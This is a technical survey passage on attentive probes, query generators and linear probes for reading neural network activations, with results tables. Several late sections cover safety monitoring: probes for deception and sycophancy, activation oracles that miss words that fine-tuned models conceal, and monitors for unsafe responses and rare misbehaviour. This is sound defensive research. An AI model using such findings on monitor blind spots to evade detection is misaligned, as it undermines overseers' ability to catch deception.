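| FLAIR | Caption | Trained with it | Part of a vision-language model |
| HyperDAS | Description and two prompts | Frozen | Tool for locating and editing concepts |
| Slot attention | Input and other slots | Usually trained with it | Pooling layer |
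| Resampler, Q-Former | Input and other queries | Frozen | Adapter for a language model |
| DecQ | Input | Frozen | Part of an image tokenizer |
| *Reading, Not Adapting* | Input and other queries | Frozen | Probe |

### What the generator can do by itself

FLAIR shows an extreme case of leakage, in which the generator's information reaches the output without any useful reading of the image. Training rewards high similarity between the pooled image and the text for matching pairs, and low similarity for mismatched pairs. In a matching pair, the same caption is used for pooling and for comparison. If pooling and comparison use different captions in every mismatched pair, the model can tell the pairs apart by checking whether the captions agree, without using the image. When Xiao and colleagues trained it this way, training loss and retrieval accuracy both fell to 0.0. Using the same caption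 for both roles in mismatched pairs too removed the shortcut, and the correct image ranked first for 24.5% of captions.

The pooled vector is only a weighted average of image patches, but it can still contain information about the caption, because the caption determines the weights. Suppose part of each activation encodes the patch's position, so that two patches have values of +1 and −1 in every image. If one caption puts all its weight on the first patch and another puts it all on the second, the output identifies the caption and contains nothing about the image. A transformer layer usually also adds the query to the attention output, which passes on caption information more directly. *β-CLIP* omits this addition, but caption information can still reach the output through the weights.

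HyperDAS has a similar shortcut. If the prompt asks for a city's country, the edit should change the answer when the description says "country" but not when it says "language". The generator could therefore compare the description with the prompt and edit only when they match, without finding the directions that separate country from language. To block this, Sun and colleagues hide the words in the prompt that name the attribute. Some information from those words may still get through, since the frozen model's attention can copy it to later tokens.

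The simplest control is to replace the activations being pooled with the same fixed set of vectors for every example and retrain the probe. A free query then gives every example the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. With a generated query, any AUROC above 0.5 comes from the generator. If the generator also reads activations, as in HyperDAS, it should get only the raw text here. For SimPool, the control measures how much information the mean carries without token selection. A control task with arbitrary labels would not replace this test, because a generator can't predict arbitrary labels from a meaningful description.

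*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, but for steering a language model instead of reading out a label. HyperSteer, a successor to HyperDAS, turns an instruction such as "use C++ syntax" into a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. Three versions of the vector generator received different inputs. On instructions absent from training, the version given only the instruction scored 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding the text of the user's prompt raised the score to 0.480, and replacing that text with the frozen model's activations on the prompt raised it to 0.608. The text alone was therefore enough for nearly half of the total gain. The remaining 0.128 may overstate what the activations contributed, because that version also had extra trainable layers.

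A tie with a text-only control is harder to interpret, because the generator and the frozen network may both contain the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On six kinds of factual question, a reader based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with the activations, and the ordinary model also averaged 64% with only the text.

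To test whether the reader's answers came from the target model's activations or from the reader's own training, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people that the reader had not been trained on. The reader scored 0% on all six attributes. When they instead trained only the reader on invented biographies, it scored between 12% and 45%, although the target's activations could supply only the names. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest scores may be due to chance, but 45% suggests that the reader was using what it had learned in its own training. A query generator built from a language model needs the same test, with facts that only the frozen network was trained on.

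Copying the whole activation is a useful reference for methods that edit activations because it involves no learning. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares it with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that HyperDAS extends. On a film-review task, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. The effects of perpendicular parts of an activation roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. Training DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. HyperDAS uses the same kind of reward, so its edits need this comparison too. The reference works only for the half of the RAVEL score that counts intended changes, since copying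 a whole activation would usually also change the other attributes.

A generator can also miss information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines language models that are fine-tuned to describe activations but miss certain concepts. Mean-pooled linear probes could still distinguish five models that had each learned to conceal a different word, even in replies on unrelated topics. Because each word was paired with a single model, the probes may have detected some other trace of the fine-tuning. But the activations did differ in a way that a weighted sum could detect, so when a complex generator fails to report information, that is poor evidence that the frozen network lacks it.

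## Deep linear networks that generate queries

SimPool and HyperDAS compute a query vector from an input or a description. ProbeGen, which Kahana and colleagues published in October 2024, instead generates query inputs, and its generator receives no information about the example. The generator is meant to make the queries easier to learn.

### Predicting a property of a whole network

In this setting, each training example is an entire network and the label is one of its properties, such as its accuracy on new data. Public repositories hold more than a million models, and many come without this information.

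One approach is to train a classifier on the weights. The classifier should treat every ordering of the neurons in a hidden layer alike, because swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the function they compute. A layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings.

Query inputs avoid this problem. The experimenter feeds the same k inputs, p_1 to p_k, to every network f and trains a classifier C on the responses:

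ŷ = C(f(p_1), …, f(p_k))

Gradient descent adjusts the classifier and the query inputs together, while the networks stay frozen. Kahana and colleagues compare this to analysing an unknown program by running it instead of reading its code. The method works only if inputs and outputs mean the same thing in every network, so it can't handle a collection of classifiers with different classes.

The experiments used four benchmarks. In two, each network stores a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning the brightness there. A query input is a pair of coordinates, and the classifier must identify the digit (MNIST) or the item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) in the picture. The other two benchmarks contain small image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and the task is to predict their test accuracy. CIFAR10-GS uses greyscale images, and CIFAR10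 Wild Park mixes several architectures. The score for both is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order.

An attentive probe selects among activations the network has already computed, and its attention weights change with the input. A query input makes the network compute something new, and every network gets the same queries. The two methods are most alike for the picture networks, where choosing 128 points is a little like putting attention weight on 128 places, except that the points are the same for every picture. In both methods, the classifier receives only what the queries extract from an example, so poor queries limit even a good classifier.

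An attentive probe needs the frozen network's internal activations but no gradients through the network. Training query inputs requires those gradients, but applying the trained queries to a new network requires only its outputs, which an API can supply.

### Random queries do about as well as optimised ones

The usual way to learn query inputs is to treat every pixel or coordinate as a free parameter. Kahana and colleagues compared queries learned this way with random queries, for which they trained only the classifier. For the picture networks, they drew points uniformly from the square that contains the picture. For the image classifiers, they used "dead leaves" images, which consist of random overlapping shapes and look nothing like photographs.

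The table gives accuracy for the first two benchmarks and τ for the others, averaged over five seeds. The graph network is a transformer that takes the weights directly as input, with each neuron as a node.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10-GS | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph network | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph network with 128 queries | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
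| 128 optimised queries | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| 128 random queries | 0.959 | 0.856 | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| 128 ProbeGen queries | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random queries score almost five percentage points higher than optimised ones, while on MNIST and Wild Park the two perform about equally well. Kahana and colleagues say on their project page that synthetic queries are as effective as optimised ones, but on CIFAR10-GS optimised queries score 0.019 higher, many times the reported uncertainty of 0.001.

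Optimisation could in principle have found the random queries, or better ones, so the problem must lie in training. Kahana and colleagues suspect overfitting. The optimised images show fine, almost adversarial patterns, which can be very effective at exposing quirks of the networks in the training set. With 128 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, the queries alone have 131,072 free parameters.

### The generator

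ProbeGen replaces each free query with

p_i = G(z_i)

where z_i is a learned code of 32 numbers and G is a generator that all the queries share. For coordinates, G has two fully connected layers. For images, it has five or six transposed convolutions, layers that enlarge an image by spreading each value over a small neighbourhood. Each one doubles the height and width, so five of them turn a single point into a 32 by 32 image. There are no activation functions between the layers, so G as a whole is linear, apart from a constant offset. Training adjusts the codes, the generator and the classifier together.

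After training, the codes are constant, so one can compute the queries once and discard G, just as one can fold an attentive probe's key matrix into its queries. G receives no information about the network being tested, so it can't leak the answer.

When the queries are images, a linear generator restricts all 128 of them to weighted mixtures of the same 32 patterns, plus a shared constant image. If their pixels were free, the queries could be completely unrelated images. A single linear layer already imposes this restriction, so the restriction is not a reason to make the generator deep.

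### What depth changes

Two stacked linear layers compute B(Az) = (BA)z, so a single matrix W = BA computes the same function. The same is true of deeper stacks. Depth therefore adds no expressive power, but it changes the path that gradient descent takes.

The simplest example has one number per layer, so that w = ab. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and η the step size. Training w directly changes it by −ηg. Training the two factors changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, so w changes by about

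−η(a² + b²)g

If a and b are equal and positive, the step is −2ηwg, which is proportional to the current size of w. Under the same gradient, a component of size 1 moves ten times as far as one of size 0.1. With three equal layers, it moves about 22 times as far.

The main directions of a matrix behave similarly. Directions that are already strong grow quickly and weak ones hardly move, so training tends to build its solution from a few strong patterns. This is an example of implicit regularisation, a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from the training method rather than a penalty in the loss. Kahana and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues on this effect in deep linear networks. ProbeGen is more complicated because its codes are also learned and the gradients pass through thousands of nonlinear networks, so the effect is a plausible but unproven explanation.

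Activation functions between the layers would remove the restriction to 32 patterns. A nonlinear generator can give each query details that the other queries don't share, which restores some of the flexibility of optimizing pixels directly. When Kahana and colleagues added activation functions, overfitting increased and test performance fell.

The key matrix of an attentive probe is also an extra linear layer, but full-length queries did just as well without it on MAE ViT-B. This may be because each head has its own block of the key matrix, so the heads share much less than ProbeGen's queries do.

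### How large the gain is

ProbeGen scores highest on all four benchmarks. On Wild Park, it orders 3.4% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 5.6% for optimised queries. It uses 30 to 1,000 times less computation than the other leading methods.

Random queries are the more informative baseline because they require no learning. On Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen gains 6.9 points over optimised queries but only 2.1 over random ones. Its gain over random queries is also slightly smaller on MNIST (2.5 points against 2.9) and Wild Park (0.039 against 0.043). CIFAR10-GS is again the exception, with a larger gain over random queries (0.040) than over optimised ones (0.021).

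Kahana and colleagues also varied the number of queries. On Fashion-MNIST, 32 generated queries beat 128 optimised ones by almost four points but did slightly worse than 128 random ones. On CIFAR10, 16 generated queries were clearly better than 128 optimised ones. ProbeGen therefore needs fewer queries, which matters if each one is a paid call to someone else's model.

Another ablation replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, still without activation functions. The convolutional generator did better at every depth tested. A fully connected generator with the same dimensions overfitted so badly that the comparison had to use a narrower one. For images, much of the benefit therefore comes from convolutions, which encourage neighbouring pixels to vary together, and not from linearity alone.

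### Why a generator helps with coordinates

The results on picture networks are harder to explain. Each query there has only two numbers, and a linear map from 32 dimensions to two can produce any set of 128 points, so the generator doesn't restrict the queries. There are also no convolutions, and free queries have only 256 parameters that could overfit. A preference for a few strong patterns wouldn't obviously help either, because in the extreme case it would put all 128 points on one line, which would sample the picture poorly.

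Kahana and colleagues found that directly optimised points were scattered around the picture, some far outside it. Each network learned to reproduce brightness only inside the picture, so its output elsewhere is arbitrary and its gradients there are probably a poor guide to where a point should move. A directly optimised point that starts outside the picture may therefore never move inside it.

A generator moves the points jointly. With p_i = A z_i + b, shrinking A pulls all 128 points towards b in a single step, and changing b shifts them all by the same amount. The useful gradients from points inside the frame can therefore also move the outside points into it.

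Random points are a partial test of this, because all of them lie inside the image. On Fashion-MNIST, they gain 4.8 points over optimised queries and ProbeGen gains 6.9, so most of ProbeGen's gain there may come from keeping the queries inside the image. On MNIST, random points gain only 0.4 points, compared with 2.9 for ProbeGen. MNIST digits sit in the middle 20 by 20 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, so about half of the uniformly drawn points land on the empty border. ProbeGen's points cluster where the digits are, and it makes 61% fewer errors than random points on MNIST, compared with 15% fewer on Fashion-MNIST.

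A generator also changes the effective step size and the starting positions, and either could account for part of the gain. The obvious control would be to optimise free points that start inside the frame and can't leave it, with a tuned step size. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) keeps points inside the frame by passing the output of its own version of the generator through a tanh, which limits each coordinate to between −1 and 1. It also changes other parts of the method, so its results don't isolate the effect of this limit.

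### What the learned queries look like

ProbeGen's points for picture networks are easy to interpret. When Kahana and colleagues coloured each point with the brightness that a network returned there, people could recognise the digit, although the 128 points cover less than 20% of the pixels. The points are the same for every picture, so they mark the region where digits usually appear rather than the strokes of any particular digit.

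The images for CIFAR10 classifiers gain visible structure as the generator gets deeper, but they don't depict recognisable objects. Fully connected generators produce very little structure even with five layers, so the structure must come from stacking convolutions, not from depth alone. Nonlinear generators produce more repetitive, local patterns.

The responses are more informative than the images. Each Wild Park network returns ten class probabilities per query, and these are more concentrated for accurate networks and closer to uniform for inaccurate ones. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 when one class has all the probability to ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely. A classifier that received only the entropy of each response reached a τ of 0.877, compared with 0.932 for the full responses and 0.817 for a graph network that reads every weight.

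So a network's confidence on strange images is a good predictor of its accuracy on real ones. ProbeGen's classifier could therefore rely on entropy, though this doesn't show that it does. The images may not need to be special either, since random images with full responses reached 0.893. A later section discusses whether people can interpret learned queries in general.

### How many queries identify a network

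A network defines a function on infinitely many inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that whether a finite set of queries can fully capture that function depends on the activation function.

Suppose the networks have q parameters and are analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point. Networks built with tanh, sigmoid or sine are analytic. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 query inputs, two such networks that give the same responses to all of them compute the same function everywhere, much as n + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree n. A pair of networks has 2q parameters in total, and each query on which the pair agrees gives an equation in those parameters. A typical query removes at least one dimension from the set of pairs that still agree, until only pairs that agree on every input are left.

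ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, can hide a difference between the queries. Suppose the queries are the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

ReLU(x − 0.12) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.15) + ReLU(x − 0.18)

rises from zero at 0.12 to 0.03 at 0.15, returns to zero at 0.18 and stays there. It is zero at every query, so the responses can't distinguish it from a network that always returns zero. A narrower bump defeats any finite set of queries. Sarangi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for ReLU networks: with enough random queries, any network that matches the responses is close to the original on average.

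Access to hidden activations greatly reduces the number of queries. If the activation function is invertible, like tanh, one can undo it at each layer and recover the weights by solving linear equations. For almost all networks, this takes only one more query than the width of the widest layer. A picture network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs has 1,251 parameters, so the general theorem asks for 2,503 queries. With hidden activations and tanh, 33 would be enough. (The picture networks in the experiments use sine, which isn't invertible, so the smaller number doesn't strictly apply to them.)

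When a query to an attention layer has a single token, the softmax gives that token a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the response depends only on the value matrices. Longer queries then reveal how the layer computes its attention weights. The proof covers stacks of attention layers without the feedforward and normalisation layers of a real transformer.

These theorems don't explain why ProbeGen works with 128 queries, far fewer than 2,503. Predicting a digit or an accuracy takes much less information than identifying the whole function. The theorems also give no reason to learn the queries, because almost any random choice identifies the network. Any benefit from learning them has to come when queries are few and the classifier has limited training data, conditions the theorems don't cover.

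### Reading the hidden layers too

Sarangi and colleagues turned the idea into a method called HiddenProbe, which feeds learned queries to a network and classifies the activations of all its layers along with the outputs. For picture networks, it uses ProbeGen's two-layer generator with the added tanh. HiddenProbe has about as many parameters as ProbeGen and scored higher in every comparison between the two.

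Several of the gains are small. On Wild Park, τ rose from 0.932 to 0.940 (standard error 0.006 for each), and on Fashion-MNIST accuracy rose from 0.877 to 0.886. The largest gain was in predicting the accuracy of classifiers trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where τ rose from 0.873 to 0.957. A method that reads the weights had reached 0.931 on the same task, so the outputs on ProbeGen's queries must have been missing information that the weights contain.

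HiddenProbe's version for small transformers has a nonlinear generator. It reached a τ of 0.920 on transformers trained on MNIST, compared with 0.898 for ProbeGen. Hidden activations may account for the whole difference, but the result shows that a generator needn't be linear to produce useful queries.

### Queries for a single layer

Every training step of ProbeGen runs several complete networks and computes gradients through them, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) introduces ProbeX, which instead applies learned vectors to one hidden layer's weight matrix. For a weight matrix X and a learned vector u, the response is Xu.

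These responses can be the same for different matrices. For example, if a layer has two inputs and one output, and u = (1, 0), the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give the response 1, because u is zero at the second input. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, prove that such pairs of matrices always exist when there are fewer learned vectors than inputs. Their method, MVProbe, adds responses of the form XᵀXu, which differ in the example: they are (1, 0) and (1, 5). It also applies learned vectors to the output side of the matrix.

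*The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the weight matrix instead of the queries. The models in these tests are fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model, so the paper's method, DSProbe, subtracts the pretrained weights before applying the learned vectors. A refined version, R-DSProbe, learns what to subtract, starting from the average of the training models' weights.

The table gives results on Model Jungle, a collection of fine-tuned models. Each model was trained on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the task is to predict which ones, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

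| Method | Tested by | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeGen | Heo and colleagues | 78.3% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 61.3% |
| ProbeX | Heo and colleagues | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| MVProbe | Heo and colleagues | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| MVProbe | Shin and colleagues | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| DSProbe | Shin and colleagues | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
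| R-DSProbe | Shin and colleagues | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

ProbeGen does worst on this task, but it was designed for a different one. The queries here are vectors for the inside of a network, where there is no image structure for convolutions to use.

The theorem about indistinguishable matrices explains only part of MVProbe's lead over ProbeX. On ResNet, MVProbe already reaches 90.4% with only the plain responses Xu, so most of its lead there comes from how it processes the responses. Shin and colleagues also extended MVProbe to third-order responses, which can separate still more matrices. Compared with an equally large version without them, the extended model's accuracy was higher on ResNet (93.7% versus 92.4%) but lower on DINO (77.2% versus 78.6%).

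DSProbe's gain must come from easier training, as it does with stacked linear layers, because the method adds no information. Subtracting the pretrained matrix W_0 from W changes the response from Wu to Wu − W_0u, and W_0u is the same for every model. The same is true of the responses that use WᵀW. A classifier could learn to subtract this constant. One likely reason training is easier is that MVProbe rescales each model's responses to a standard spread. If the shared part has a spread of 10 and fine-tuning adds differences of 0.1, rescaling shrinks those differences to 0.01. Subtracting the shared part first brings them up to about 1.

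## Attentive and linear probes compared on language models

How much a learned query improves on a linear probe depends partly on which linear probe it is compared with. An attentive probe with a position bias can approximate both mean pooling and last-token pooling, so it should easily outperform a linear probe that uses whichever of these suits the task badly. A harder test is to compare it with the better of the two linear probes after that probe has been well trained.

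### The last token, the mean and one query

Kantamneni and colleagues worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, on prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose between a last-token probe and an attentive one. The drop in the sparse autoencoders' share of wins mentioned earlier, from 19.6% to 8.7%, matches a change from 9 to 4 datasets out of 46, although the paper says there were 60 datasets. The whole change therefore comes from about five datasets, where the last token probably lacked information that other tokens had. It isn't clear whether a learned query is needed to read this information, because the options didn't include a plain mean over the tokens.

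McKenzie and colleagues also included a mean probe among the six kinds they trained on about 8,000 synthetic messages, using layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The attentive, softmax and mean probes did best, with small gaps between them. The attentive probe came first on the development data, with a mean AUROC above 0.95. The softmax probe scored slightly higher on the test data, although it has only one learned vector, so a query separate from the value vector made little difference for this task.

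The last-token probe did poorly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The last token's activation could in principle summarise them, but a language model is trained to predict the next word, which may not require a summary of the stakes. The maximum and rolling-mean probes nearly matched the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may determine the label.

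### Where the evidence sits

Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI found that whether the mean or the last token works better as a fixed rule depends on the data. They probed an early, a middle and a late layer of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on two collections of datasets. The mean generally beat the last token on MOSAIC, which includes product reviews, short biographies and questions from bank customers. The reverse was generally true on the other collection, which comes from an earlier study called "Neurons in a Haystack".

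| Attentive probe | Against the mean | Against the last token |
|---|---|---|
| One head, MOSAIC | Mixed | Not reported |
| Eight heads, MOSAIC | Mostly better | Not reported |
| One head, Neurons in a Haystack | Better | Not reported |
| Eight heads, Neurons in a Haystack | Not reported | Not clearly better |

A single query therefore gave a clear gain where the mean was the wrong rule, but no consistent gain where the mean was right. Shabalin and Belrose conclude that attentive probes mostly match the mean or the last token, whichever is better for the dataset. That still helps someone who doesn't know in advance which rule to pick, but they could also use validation data to choose between two linear probes.

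More heads improved accuracy on MOSAIC, and going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. One possible reason is that some of these datasets have many classes, and a single head has to use the same query for all of them. Another is that two heads can combine the fixed rules, with one head returning the mean and the other using its position bias to return the last token. A linear probe on the concatenated mean and last-token activations would show how much of the gain this explains.

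The results also depended on the optimiser. The eight-head probe beat mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW every time, and beat those trained with L-BFGS most of the time. McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes with AdamW, so their attentive probe's small lead over the mean-pooled probe might shrink or disappear if the mean-pooled probe were better trained.

### The Gemini team's test on public datasets

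Kramár and colleagues reran their designs on some of the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, again with Gemma-2-9B. Their attentive probe has ten heads, which read the output of a small two-layer network instead of the raw activations. The table gives the median AUROC over 100 seeds. The logistic regression results come from Kantamneni and colleagues and use the last token. The linear probe in the last column is Kramár and colleagues' own and averages over all tokens.

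| Dataset | Attentive, ten heads | Logistic regression, last token | Linear, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Virtue ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| News, technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News, entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| News, politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
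| Short description | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The median over the nine datasets is 0.983 for the attentive probe and 0.951 for logistic regression. The paper's running text gives medians of 0.975 and 0.944 and mentions 12 datasets, but the gap is about the same. Almost half of the total gain comes from one dataset, commonsense morality.

Even there, the queries may not account for most of the improvement. Kramár and colleagues compare their score of 0.94 with the 0.86 in the earlier paper, whose attentive probe had one head and no network beneath it. They suggest that the network explains the difference. If the figures are comparable, a single query on raw activations added about 0.03 to logistic regression's score of 0.83, and the network and extra heads added another 0.08.

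The linear probe in the last column has a median of only 0.81. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to their training settings, which were chosen for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. But this probe also takes the mean over tokens instead of using the last one, and the pattern across datasets suggests that this matters. The mean does about as well as the last token on news topics, where almost any word can indicate the topic. It does much worse on the ethics datasets, where the label often depends on how two parts of a text fit together, such as a duty and an excuse for neglecting it. Only tokens that come after both parts can represent that relation, and the mean mixes them with all the earlier ones.

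The weak baseline also inflates one of the paper's conclusions. Kramár and colleagues report that the choice of design matters about ten times as much as the choice of seed on these datasets. The ratio compares the 0.109 gap between their best design and their own linear probe with the average gain of 0.011 from picking the best seed. With logistic regression as the baseline, the gap is about 0.03, or roughly three times the effect of the seed.

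Designs built for long inputs had no advantage here. The rolling-window probe and the hard maximum both had a median of 0.979, slightly below the ordinary attentive probe, even though the ordinary probe had missed most of the attacks in very long prompts. Dilution seems to do little harm in prompts of at most about a thousand tokens.

### Predicting mistakes and forecasts

Miftakhova and Zaytsev used probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a language model will answer it wrongly. They tested five models with up to about nine billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. The attentive probe beat the linear one by as much as 23.1 AUROC points, the largest reported gain for a learned query on language models.

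That linear probe was a weak baseline. It averages over all the prompt's tokens at the last layer, although the paper's analysis finds the strongest signal in intermediate layers, so part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. The baselines also don't include a linear probe on the prompt's last token, where the model starts its answer and may already have combined the information it has about the question.

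Miftakhova and Zaytsev also changed the labels. The usual label records whether the model's most likely answer is wrong. They instead used a soft target, the share of wrong answers in ten samples. If a model's most likely answer to a question is correct but it gets the question wrong 40% of the time when sampled, the usual label is 0, as if there were no risk. The soft target would be about 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

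Soft targets raised the attentive probe's AUROC by 0.5 to 4.8 points on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and by 0 to 5.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A linear probe could plausibly benefit from soft targets too, but the experiment didn't train one on them, so these gains aren't evidence about pooling.

Sarfati and colleagues used probes to estimate whether a language model's forecasts of real events would turn out to be correct. The probes pooled activations from the model's reasoning using the mean, a learned query or a covariance. Their probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence: forecasts given a 70% probability of being correct were right closer to 70% of the time. This is good evidence for reading activations instead of trusting stated confidence, but the main comparison is between the probes and stated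 confidence, not between pooling rules.

Covariance pooling is an alternative to a learned query, and it can also detect patterns that are lost in the mean. It multiplies pairs of learned projections of each activation and averages the products over tokens. In the earlier example, one input has activations 1 and −1 and the other has 0 and 0. Their average squares are 1 and 0, so covariance pooling separates them without selecting a token. It still divides by the number of tokens, so a signal in a few tokens of a long text would shrink, as it does in the mean.

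### When the experimenter has already selected the tokens

Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and learned-query pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They probed for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

Their probes read only part of each conversation. For deception, each training pair contains the same true statement twice, once after a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest and once after one that describes it as deceptive. The probe reads only the statement, which is 7 of 56 tokens in one example. Otherwise, a query could tell the two apart by attending to the word "deceptive" in the system prompt. For sycophancy, the probe reads only the assistant's reply, which is 12 of 84 tokens in one example. This removes most of the irrelevant text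 before pooling, so a learned query can help much less.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such manual selection helps. The study trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a model's answer is after the model has written it. It evaluated them with the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a probe's scores identify the answers to discard. The ratio is 1 if the scores rank the answers perfectly and 0 if they rank them randomly. The table gives averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for a small multilayer probe on a middle layer. The last column shows results for training on summaries and testing on questions.

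| Activations the probe reads | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Mean of prompt tokens | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Restricting the mean to answer tokens raised the score from 0.33 to 0.58 without adding parameters. Many of the answers are only a word or two long, so a mean over all tokens consists almost entirely of the prompt. An attentive probe might well beat that mean by a wide margin, but if the start of the answer is known, averaging only the answer tokens also gives a large gain. A learned query should help most when the evidence is in a few tokens whose positions aren't known in advance.

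In the table, the last answer token and the mean of the answer tokens score almost the same when the probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on, but the mean scores far higher on a different task. Choosing between these pooling rules with validation data from the training distribution would have missed this difference.

### New tasks and new models

Stacey and colleagues also varied the probe's architecture while still using middle-layer activations. For a held-out dataset, the probe trained on a mixture of other datasets, some with the same task.

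| Probe | Same dataset | Held-out dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, closed form with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

They conclude that architecture makes little difference to robustness. The two transformer probes use attention, but neither is the one-query probe, so this is only indirect evidence about learned queries. On a different task, repeated runs of the four-layer network on Llama had a standard deviation of 0.05, so most of the gaps between designs on Llama could be noise. The exception may be the two-layer transformer, which does worse than the simpler designs.

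The biggest difference is between two linear probes fitted in different ways. The closed-form method, which solves for the best weights on the training data, scored 0.05 on a different task, against 0.26 for gradient descent. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, and an activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit the training labels exactly, including their noise. Gradient descent that stops early usually ends with smaller weights. A ridge penalty also shrinks the weights, but it closed only part of the gap. An attentive probe could therefore look much more robust than a linear probe or no more robust at all, depending on how the linear probe was fitted.

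All the probes lost much of their accuracy on new data, and a method without a probe often did better. This method uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, so it needs no training data and its score can't fall when the training data change. It scored 0.57 on short answers from Llama, and almost no probe beat that outside its own training distribution. On longer answers, this method was no better than chance either.

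A monitor may also need to work on a model other than the one it was trained on. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) makes this possible by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Models with activations of different widths then produce vectors of the same length, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another.

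To detect unsafe responses, Bakker and Louizos compute these angles for every token of the response, average them and apply a linear probe. Tested on the model it was trained on, this probe reached an AUROC of 94.9% on BeaverTails and 87.5% on Toxic-chat, two sets of prompts that include harmful requests. Linear probes on the original activations reached 96.5% and 88.6%. A learned query could add at most 5.1 points to the mean's result on BeaverTails. It would also have to keep selecting the right tokens when the probe is moved to a new model, whereas a mean has no learned weights that could stop working. When they moved probes to a new model, choosing the source model by its results on other models, AUROC was 86.4% on BeaverTails and 83.6% on Toxic-chat.

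### A handful of positive examples

Confirmed cases of a model misbehaving may be very rare, while examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes under this imbalance, with 1 to 10 positive examples. The tasks were detecting spam emails using layer 20 activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negative examples, and detecting dishonest answers using layer 50 activations of Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negative examples.

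For the five best probes, training on all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit was almost zero. On spam, attentive probes had lower AUROC with the imbalanced data. With balanced classes, they often caught a high share of the spam at a false positive rate of 1%.

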